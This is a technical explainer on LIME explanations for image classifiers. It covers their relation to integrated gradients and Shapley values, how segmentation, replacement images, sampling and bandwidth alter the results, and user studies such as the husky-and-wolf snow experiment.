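LIME is most accurate when the classifier itself is linear. Let the score be a sum over pixels, with pixel u contributing its value xᵤ times a coefficient λᵤ. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the limit weight of superpixel j is then

βⱼ = sum over the pixels u in j of λᵤ × (original value of u − replacement value of u).

This holds for any bandwidth. The intercept is the classifier's score for the replacement image, and the intercept plus all the weights exactly equals its score for the original image.

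Because of the difference in brackets, a weight always compares the photo with its replacement. If the two look alike in a superpixel, that superpixel's weight is close to zero, however large the coefficients are. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this on a handwritten digit with a linear classifier whose largest coefficients were in the lower right corner. That corner was black in both the image and its replacement, so LIME gave it a weight of zero.

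LIME can also give a weight of zero to a region that the classifier uses, such as a patch of snow. Suppose a classifier measures how white the patch is by giving each of its 100 pixels a coefficient of 0.01, and the patch has an average brightness of 0.95. If LIME replaces the patch with black, the patch's weight is 0.95. By default, LIME replaces the patch with its own average colour, and the weight is then exactly 0, even if the snow has visible texture, because the pixels' differences from their average sum to zero. A weight of zero is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a region, unless the replacement would have removed the property that the classifier might be using.

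### Integrated gradients

The formula for linear classifiers links LIME to integrated gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to individual pixels that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with small changes in a pixel's value, so unlike LIME it needs a classifier that supplies gradients as well as scores.

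A gradient taken at the original photo can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, but setting the input to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. A network's score can flatten in the same way when the network is very confident in a label.

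Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging over a path. The user picks a baseline image x′, often plain black, and blends it gradually into the photo x. The attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over all the blends x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1,

where F is the score. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the score. In general the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the average with 20 to 300 blends.

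Sundararajan and colleagues supported the method with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, and argued that these lead to the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms that single out the method.

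For a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to pixel u is λᵤ everywhere. If the baseline is LIME's replacement image, integrated gradients assigns pixel u the value λᵤ times its difference from the replacement, and these values sum over a superpixel to exactly LIME's limit weight. Real networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how closely the two methods agree on them. For 1,000 images from each of two collections, they compared LIME's five highest-weighted superpixels with the top five by summed integrated gradients. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

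| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | large photos | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | large photos | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | large photos | 0.35 |

Choosing superpixels at random would give an index of about 0.05. An index of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three superpixels out of five. The overlap shrinks as networks become more complex, although the change from tiny images to large photos may also contribute. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the numerical values differed considerably even where the lists agreed. They also note that the link disappears for classifiers whose output changes in steps, such as random forests, because their gradients are zero almost everywhere.

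They did not test which method was more faithful, and the overlap does not show which one was. If both methods highlight the snow, this is less reassuring than agreement between two independent tests, because both methods compare the photo with the same replacement image, and their results coincide by construction when the network is nearly linear.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Another way to divide up a score comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a team should share what they earn together. In a photo, the superpixels are the team and the score is the earnings. Start with everything hidden, reveal the superpixels one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score rises at each step. A superpixel's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

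φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × (f(S with j) − f(S)).

Here d is the number of superpixels, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the score when only the superpixels in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the superpixels in which exactly the members of S come before j.

In the wolf photo with three superpixels, the animal raises the score by 0.15 if it appears before the snow and by 0.20 if it appears after. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.175. The snow gets 0.625 and the trees get 0. These are also LIME's weights when all masks count equally, since both methods split the joint effect of two superpixels equally between them. The methods differ when three or more superpixels act together. If a detector needs p superpixels, each has a Shapley value of 1/p and a LIME weight of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. For ten superpixels, the Shapley value is 0.1 and the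 LIME weight is 0.002.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that Shapley values are the right choice for any explanation that adds up one number per feature. They proved that no other choice has all three of the following properties:

- Local accuracy: the explanation's total for the original input equals the classifier's score.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the original input gets 0.
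- Consistency: if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these properties. In the equal-weight wolf fit, the surrogate predicts 0.8875 for a photo that scores 0.90, a small violation of local accuracy. For the detector that needs ten superpixels, the surrogate predicts 0.01, but the true score is 1.

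Lundberg and Lee then showed that LIME's own regression can produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives a mask with s visible superpixels the sample weight

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with exactly s visible. When everything is visible or everything is hidden, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the original photo and on the fully hidden one. With 100 superpixels, the masks that show exactly one have a combined weight of 1, as do the masks that hide exactly one. All the masks that show exactly 50 have a combined weight of only 0.04. LIME with default settings relies mostly on half-hidden copies, whereas KernelSHAP emphasises both nearly intact and nearly empty ones.

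*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that exact Shapley values take at least 2ᵈ operations to compute. KernelSHAP therefore also works from a sample of masks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME's regression and confirms that LIME's own sample weights do not satisfy Shapley's axioms.

The sample weights can completely change what LIME's weights measure. *Explaining by Removing* shows that if the regression gives weight only to the original photo and the copies missing a single superpixel, it is equivalent to hiding superpixels one at a time. The table applies the three weightings to rules that involve three superpixels.

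| Rule | One hidden at a time | All masks equal (LIME with a large bandwidth) | Shapley weights (KernelSHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 1 each | 0.25 each | 0.33 each |
| Any one suffices | 0 each | 0.25 each | 0.33 each |
| Each adds a third | 0.33 each | 0.33 each | 0.33 each |

Hiding one superpixel at a time gives a different result for each rule, but it identifies none of the three superpixels when any one of them is enough. KernelSHAP identifies all three under every rule, but its weights don't distinguish the rules. Its intercept doesn't either, because KernelSHAP fixes it at the score of the fully hidden photo, which is 0 in all three cases.

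*Explaining by Removing* nevertheless prefers Shapley values, because they account for joint effects and still add up to the full change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues are less convinced, and give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise in the score to the first input, because that input limits the score all along the path, while the Shapley calculation credits each input with half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also object that Shapley values depend on mixtures of photo and baseline that may look like nothing in the training data. The same objection applies to LIME's masked copies.

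Shapley values also conflict with the aim of a short explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) observes that KernelSHAP cannot limit an explanation to K features, because it gives every feature a value, and that LIME can, but with no guarantee about which features it selects. If K is 1 and either the muzzle or the snow alone would produce the label, the two are equally good candidates. Which one LIME keeps then depends on chance differences between the masks, so the explanation may show only the muzzle.

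## Which settings change a LIME explanation?

Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can differ. Part of the difference comes from the random choice of masks, and it shrinks as the number of masks grows. The rest comes from the user's settings, such as the segmentation and the replacement image. Changing these settings changes the values that the weights converge to, so using more masks will not remove this part of the difference.

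### Segmentation

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognise malaria in microscope pictures of blood cells, with 96% test accuracy. For 85 infected cells that the network labelled correctly, they used the Jaccard index to measure how well the superpixel with the largest LIME weight matched the area that people had marked as the sign of infection. Here the index compares areas instead of lists.

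| Segmentation | Average overlap with the human marks |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, standard version | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Felzenszwalb's algorithm groups pixels by the strength of the edges between them and produces patches of very uneven size. Compact-Watershed grows patches outwards from chosen starting points and keeps them compact. The ranking depends heavily on tuning, because Schallner and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to maximise the overlap used to rank them. Tuning alone moved Quickshift from last place to the middle of the ranking.

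A high overlap doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. If the network recognised infected cells by a staining artefact at the edge of the cell, a faithful explanation would highlight that edge and have a lower overlap than a wrong explanation that highlighted the parasite. The overlap also depends on how closely the patches follow the parasite's outline. It is low if LIME correctly picks the patch containing the parasite but that patch covers half the cell. Finding out which segmentation gives the most faithful explanation would require hiding the highlighted patches and measuring how far the network's score falls.

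### The document-image study

Telnoff and colleagues ran a test of this kind on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes. They also had reason to suspect a shortcut, because many of the pages carry identification codes specific to a class, and earlier studies had found that networks often rely on these codes. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 320,000 scans and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that look alike.

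They compared Quickshift and SLIC with regions suited to documents. Text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and they used these boxes as regions, either alone or with a grid dividing the rest of the page. They also tried a plain grid of 16 rectangles, regardless of where the text was.

Consistency in the table is the average rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs, where 1 means the same order every time. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the network's score as regions are restored to a fully masked page, from the highest weight to the lowest. A high value means the top regions are enough to produce the label. For the deletion score, regions are masked in the same order, starting from the full page, so a low value is better.

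| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

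Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to regions that follow the structure of the document. That fits the text boxes' insertion and deletion scores, but not the consistency scores, because the plain grid gave the most consistent explanations. The number of regions explains consistency better. LIME needs far fewer masks to estimate 16 weights than to estimate hundreds, and consistency fell steadily as the grid became finer.

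The insertion and deletion scores also need careful interpretation. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, even though the text boxes were the same. This is probably because the background then turned black too, so the network received a mostly black page until the procedure restored the background.

The identification codes allow a more direct comparison. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, the explanation based on text boxes gave the code the largest weight of any region. The explanations based on SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so someone looking at the top few regions would have missed it. A SLIC patch often combines the small code with the blank paper around it, and the code may also be spread over several patches.

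This comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents based on the text boxes' success. They don't report how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. They also replaced hidden segments with black and used a different distance measure and bandwidth from the software's defaults. Still, a segmentation that never isolates the spurious feature can hide a shortcut that another segmentation exposes.

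### Choosing regions by meaning

Some variants of LIME let a person or another network set the boundaries between regions. In *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines an object by hand or loads a ready-made outline. The program then divides the inside and the outside into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline and combines, for example, the edge of a skin lesion with the surrounding skin. The user also chooses how finely to divide each part.

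Drawing regions by hand takes time, and users will outline the things they already suspect. DSEG-LIME draws the regions automatically. According to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), it uses large pretrained segmentation models such as Segment Anything, which outline whole objects instead of patches of similar colour. It arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so a user can start with the whole dog and then ask about its parts.

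Object outlines suit questions such as whether the network relied on the animal or the background, but they don't guarantee a faithful explanation. The network may rely on something that isn't an object, such as a texture that covers part of the dog and part of the floor. A large region may also contain both a real clue and a spurious one.

### The replacement image

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) shows how much the replacement image matters, using a photo of a husky divided into 11 superpixels. Inception v3 gave the intact photo an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". Sokol and Flach hid every superpixel except the one with the largest LIME weight. The probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77% when they filled the hidden areas with average colours, but only 9% when they used black, and the network's first choice became "Siberian husky" at 59%.

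Filling hidden superpixels with black instead of average colours also changed the explanation. The weights of the two most important superpixels went from 0.41 and 0.33 to 0.30 and 0.33, which reversed their order. Sokol and Flach used the same masks both times, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

Filling hidden superpixels with their average colour often removes too little, because the edges between neighbouring superpixels remain and can be enough to show the outline of a dog. Small superpixels tend to have a nearly uniform colour already, so replacing them changes almost nothing. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) masked a photo of an indigo bunting that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with 99.5% confidence. The scores of the masked copies covered the whole range from low to high when the hidden superpixels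 were black, but most stayed near the top with average colours, which left the surrogate little variation to fit.

Sokol and Flach also observe that average colours turn snow into an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. This makes LIME understate the importance of snow. Sokol and Flach take the observation as a reason to doubt that snow was important in the 2016 paper's husky example, but it is a better reason to distrust an explanation that leaves the snow out.

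### Why masked photos are unnatural

Black or grey patches remove more information, but they create pictures unlike the intact photographs the network was trained on. If the score drops when patches cover half of a dog, the grey shapes may have caused the drop instead of the loss of the dog.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photo that a network labelled "freight car" with probability 0.83. In one masked copy, grey patches covered the background but the car was still there, and the probability fell to 0.003. Across 100,000 masked copies of 200 photos, the network classified about a fifth as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom with overlapping fronds), three of its 1,000 classes. It was evidently responding to the pattern of grey patches, whatever the photo showed.

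This also makes the weights less stable. If nearly every masked copy gets a score close to zero, the few exceptions determine the fit, and those exceptions change with each new set of masks.

Agarwal and Nguyen's variant, LIME-G, keeps the same masks and regression but fills the gaps with an inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. To check that inpainting removes an object, they erased the birds from 1,000 photos in several ways and ran Inception v3 on the results. The classifier had identified 92% of the original birds. It still identified the species in 26% of the photos with a blurred bird and 13% of those with a grey one, probably because the silhouette remained, compared with 9% of the inpainted photos.

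LIME-G gave more consistent heat maps than LIME across five random sets of 500 masks. Its deletion score on ImageNet, where lower is better, was 0.117 against 0.136 for LIME. The two were about equal on a third measure, which tests whether the network recognises the highlighted patch by itself. LIME-G also located the labelled object slightly better, with an error rate of 26.6% against 28.1%, but this comparison has the same flaw as the malaria one, because a heat map that correctly points to the snow counts as an error.

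Inpainting can hide a shortcut because the inpainter fills a gap with whatever usually goes with the surroundings. If a mask hides one patch of snow and leaves others visible, the inpainter will probably paint more snow, so the patch's weight will be close to zero even if the network depends on snow. Similarly, when Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and inpainted the whole background, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the scene.

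### The number of masks and the random seed

LIME's random seed determines which masks it draws. Running LIME twice with the same seed gives the same explanation, but Sokol and Flach point out that this stability is an illusion. Another seed would produce different masks and perhaps a different explanation.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain one prediction on tabular breast-cancer data 100 times, drawing 1,000 new samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations.

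Their remedy, S-LIME, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough. It applies when LIME selects features with the Lasso, which adds them one at a time. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that a new set of samples would reverse their order. If that probability is above a chosen limit, say 5%, S-LIME enlarges the sample and starts again. The new sample size is the old one times (Z₀/Z)², where Z is the test statistic for the current samples and Z₀ is its threshold at the chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, Z₀ is 1.64. If the estimated probability is 20%, Z is 0.84, and 1,000 samples become about 3,800.

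Zhou and colleagues set a maximum sample size because more masks can't rank two regions that affect the score equally, as the muzzle and the snow might.

Using more superpixels requires more masks and also changes how the masked copies score. Rashid and colleagues explained the classification of a hyena photo using 1,000 masks, with hidden superpixels filled in with average colours. With 50 superpixels, the explanation picked out distinct regions. As the number rose to 200, the masked copies' scores became more alike, and the superpixels' weights became smaller and more even. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to LIME's random choice of whether to hide each superpixel, which almost never produces a copy close to the original.

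Their alternative makes every possible number of visible superpixels equally likely, as the 2016 paper did. They then multiply each copy's sample weight by a correction factor so that the regression still estimates the result coin tosses would give. This correction largely undoes the change in emphasis. With 100 superpixels, the factor for a copy with one superpixel hidden is about 8 × 10⁻²⁷, so copies close to the original still have almost no influence. A user who wants those copies to have more influence must omit the correction and accept that the weights then measure something else.

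### Bandwidth

The effect of the bandwidth depends on the distance measure. With the default software's cosine distance and 100 superpixels, a bandwidth of 0.25 gives a copy with 40 hidden superpixels about twice the weight of one with 60 hidden. A bandwidth of 0.1 gives it about 68 times the weight, so the explanation depends on a small share of the masks and varies more from run to run.

With Euclidean distance, the same kernel width of 0.25 gives the masked copies almost no weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculate that a copy with just one superpixel hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. With 20 superpixels, a half-hidden copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty therefore dominates the regression and pulls all the superpixel weights towards zero.

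Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 ImageNet photos with ten seeds each. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks, and R² was close to zero. Larger bandwidths made the lists more stable. These results probably overstate the instability of the default software. Tan and colleagues define the sample weights with Euclidean distance, whereas the software's image version uses cosine distance, according to Garreau and Mardaoui and to Rashid and colleagues. The effect of a bandwidth depends on the distance, so it helps to report both.

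Tan and colleagues propose sampling nearby copies more often instead of giving distant ones a low weight. Their GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth, and weights all copies equally. With enough masks, it converges to the same explanation as LIME. In their test, its explanations were stable after 200 to 400 masks.

That stability can be uninformative. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the formula hides a superpixel about once in nine million draws, so a set of 400 copies of a photo with 50 superpixels would almost always consist of 400 untouched photos. An explanation fitted to them would repeat perfectly but contain no information about which region matters. At a bandwidth of 1, the formula hides about 27% of the superpixels, so the regression can compare copies with and without a given superpixel.

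Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the photo instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no replacement image. But with small amounts of noise, it measures how sensitive the score is to slight changes, which doesn't show what would happen if the snow were gone.

SLICE, a 2024 method for images, addresses both sampling and replacement. Knab and colleagues report that it selects superpixels using sign entropy, which measures how unpredictably a weight switches between positive and negative. It also replaces hidden superpixels with a blur that adapts to the picture.

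### A decision tree as the surrogate

A linear surrogate gives each superpixel one weight, regardless of which others are visible. In the husky photo, the second most important superpixel had a weight of about 0.33. But when Sokol and Flach added it to an image showing only the most important one, the probability of "Eskimo dog" rose just from 77% to 81%, because the two superpixels gave the network much the same information.

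LIMEtree uses a decision tree instead. Each split depends on whether one superpixel is visible, and each endpoint gives the probabilities of several classes. Unlike LIME's weights, the tree can show whether the classifier needs both of two superpixels or either one is enough. It can also explain competing classes together, for example by showing that a photo of a dog with a tennis ball is labeled "tennis ball" when the ball is visible and a breed of retriever when the ball is hidden.

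Sokol and Flach compared the two surrogates on 100 ImageNet photos, using every possible mask. For the network's top class, the weighted squared error was 0.034 for LIME and 0.007 for LIMEtree. A tree with an endpoint for every mask has no error, but it needs 2,048 endpoints for 11 superpixels, and each added superpixel doubles that number. For 100 superpixels, the tree has to be much smaller than a full one, so it is also an approximation. LIMEtree works best with a few large regions, which makes the choice of regions more important.

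### Choosing among the variants

Knab and colleagues surveyed nearly 50 variants of LIME for pictures, text, tables, sound and other data, and found no public code for half of them. Many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and different papers measure success differently, so there is no good basis for naming a best variant. A user may therefore learn more by changing the settings of ordinary LIME.

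### Checks a user can run

A simple check is to run LIME ten times with different seeds and compare the top five superpixels. If the lists differ, using four times as many masks should roughly halve the random error in each weight. If the lists still differ, several superpixels may be about equally important, or the scores may hardly vary between masked copies. Plotting the scores will help tell these two cases apart.

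The next check is to change the segmentation. Superpixels from different algorithms don't correspond one to one, so the comparison has to be between the areas of the photo that each explanation highlights. At least one segmentation should have a few large regions, and one should isolate small details that could be spurious cues, such as a code, a logo or a hospital tag.

It also helps to try average colours, black and a blur as replacements, and to look at some of the masked copies with the labels the classifier gives them. If it labels many of them "jigsaw puzzle", the explanation partly reflects the masking. If a white patch matters when black replaces it, but not when its own average colour does, it may matter for its brightness and not for its texture. Replacing it with a different texture of the same brightness would test that.

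Anyone who shows a LIME picture should report R² and how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the original photo. They should calculate R² on masks that weren't used to fit the surrogate. Even if the scores are pure noise, a regression fitted to 1,000 masks gets an R² on those same masks of about 0.1 with 100 superpixels and about 0.3 with 300. This may be why R² in the document study rose slightly with the finest grids while consistency fell.

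When different settings produce different explanations, it is better to show them all, then hide each disputed region by itself and record the classifier's score. Keeping only the picture that looks most sensible would favour explanations that highlight the animal, so the user would miss the shortcuts they are looking for.

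## Do LIME explanations help people judge a classifier?

Few people will read hundreds of LIME explanations before deciding whether to use a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore paired LIME with a second algorithm, SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick"), which chooses a small, varied set of predictions to show. They tested whether people who saw the explanations judged classifiers better. Most of these tests used text, where LIME hides words instead of superpixels, but the best-known one used photos of wolves and huskies.

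### Choosing which predictions to show

SP-LIME starts by explaining every prediction in a collection. It stores the results in an importance matrix W, which for text has a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of LIME's weight for word j in document i, or zero if the explanation leaves the word out. Each word then gets an overall importance,

Iⱼ = √(sum of Wᵢⱼ over all documents i).

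The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. For a set V of documents, the coverage is

c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over every word j that has a nonzero weight in at least one document in V.

SP-LIME looks for the B documents with the highest coverage. Each word counts only once, so a document whose explanation repeats only words already covered adds nothing. In this invented example, every nonzero weight is 1.

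| Document | Words in its explanation | Coverage by itself | Coverage added after document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.56 | (chosen first) |
| 3 | Posting, Re | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | church, faith | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks documents 2 and 4, although document 4 has the lowest coverage by itself.

Finding the best set of B documents is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. SP-LIME instead builds a set greedily, adding whichever document raises coverage most until it has B of them. The result always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. At any step, adding all B documents from the best set would close the gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of the gap on its own. The greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore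 leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the gap, and B steps leave at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the original gap, which is always less than 1/e.

The importance formula gives more weight to words that matter in many explanations, so a shortcut that affects only a few predictions has low importance and may be left out if the budget is small.

SP-LIME also needs each column to represent the same feature in every row. This holds for text, where the word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but superpixel 12 might be sky in one photo and an ear in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching superpixels by properties such as their mix of colours, but left the image version to later work.

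### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a classifier uses by training logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. No model used more than ten words for any review, and the researchers could read off which ones. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of them on average. A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the output unchanged. This is good evidence that LIME can be faithful on text, where deleting a word is straightforward, but weaker evidence for photos, where the result also depends on the superpixels and the replacement image.

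In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues planted shortcuts by adding ten artificial features to the reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user read a few explanations, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest that depended on them less. Over 800 runs, this user picked the better forest most often with SP-LIME, especially when it saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight, which a real person might not.

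### Crowd workers and two text classifiers

The next tests used real people and newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Many of the posts contain header words that have nothing to do with religion. For example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on the same posts with many of these words removed. To test which classifier worked better outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

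| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. A separate group of 100 workers judged each combination of explanation method and way of choosing posts. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with every combination, and did best with SP-LIME.

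No group saw the posts and labels without explanations, so the test doesn't show how much the explanations helped beyond reading the posts. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this newsgroup collection without noticing the problem.

Workers could also improve the worse classifier. Ten of them each read explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, and a third round brought the total to 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages. Each path through the three rounds took just under 11 minutes. It removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random. A similar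 repair is harder for an image classifier, because its input has no single entry for snow to delete.

### The husky and wolf study

For the photo test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran these photos through Inception, an image network that had already been trained, and took the values from its first max-pooling layer. They then used those values to train a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability. On 60 more photos, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

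Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, took part. They saw ten photos with the classifier's labels, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

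| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, the students who named snow also speculated about other patterns. Afterwards, they were much more certain that snow was what mattered. Only two students did not name snow at that point, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had named snow.

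The explanations probably helped, but the study can't rule out other causes. The same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow on the second viewing, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. The flaw was also easy to see, since snow accounts for all ten labels and 12 students had named it from the photos and labels alone. A shortcut that people can't recognise, such as a faint pattern left by a camera, would be a harder test.

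The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never judged a sound classifier. LIME's patchy pictures might make people suspicious of any classifier, including a good one.

### Retellings and a reproduction

The researchers trained the bad classifier on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often networks learn shortcuts like detecting snow by accident. People often retell it, though, as the story of a neural network that accidentally learned to detect snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes one such retelling from 2017 and points out that the training was deliberate. The logistic regression learned the snow rule from 20 hand-picked photos, and Inception only supplied its input values. The original paper may have added to the confusion by describing snow as something students thought "the neural network was using".

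In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, van Busschbach reproduced the technical half of the experiment, without participants. The classifier was again a logistic regression trained on 20 photos, but it used raw pixels instead of Inception's values. It labelled seven of ten test photos correctly, even though the test photos had the same bias as the training photos. Random guessing would get at least seven right about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the classifier had learned the snow rule.

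LIME highlighted snowy patches in a photo of a wolf and in one of a husky in snow. Changing the random seed, the number of masks or the replacement colour altered which patches it highlighted, though snow still stood out. For a photo of a husky without snow, LIME gave every patch a weight of zero. The classifier had labelled all the masked copies "husky", because greying out patches could not add the snow it needed for "wolf". LIME may therefore be unable to explain a label that depends on the absence of snow.

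### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether people understood a classifier instead of asking whether they trusted it. Someone who has worked out the snow rule should be able to predict the classifier's label for a new photo, including when that label is wrong. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photos. Some also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting. In the animal tasks, half the labels were wrong, so recognizing the animals didn't help participants predict the labels.

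Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation. A control group saw heat maps of the parts of a photo that tend to catch the eye, regardless of the classifier, in case any heat map makes people pay closer attention. Colin and colleagues note that the 2016 study had no such control.

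They tested six methods but not LIME. The closest was occlusion, which covers one part of the photo at a time and records the change in score. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the photo, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the values and gradients in a late layer of the network. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for four of the methods and the two comparison groups.

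| Heat map | Husky or wolf, biased classifier | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heat map, but no method helped with the foxes. The husky result is stronger evidence than the 2016 result, because different people saw each kind of explanation and the unrelated heat maps didn't help.

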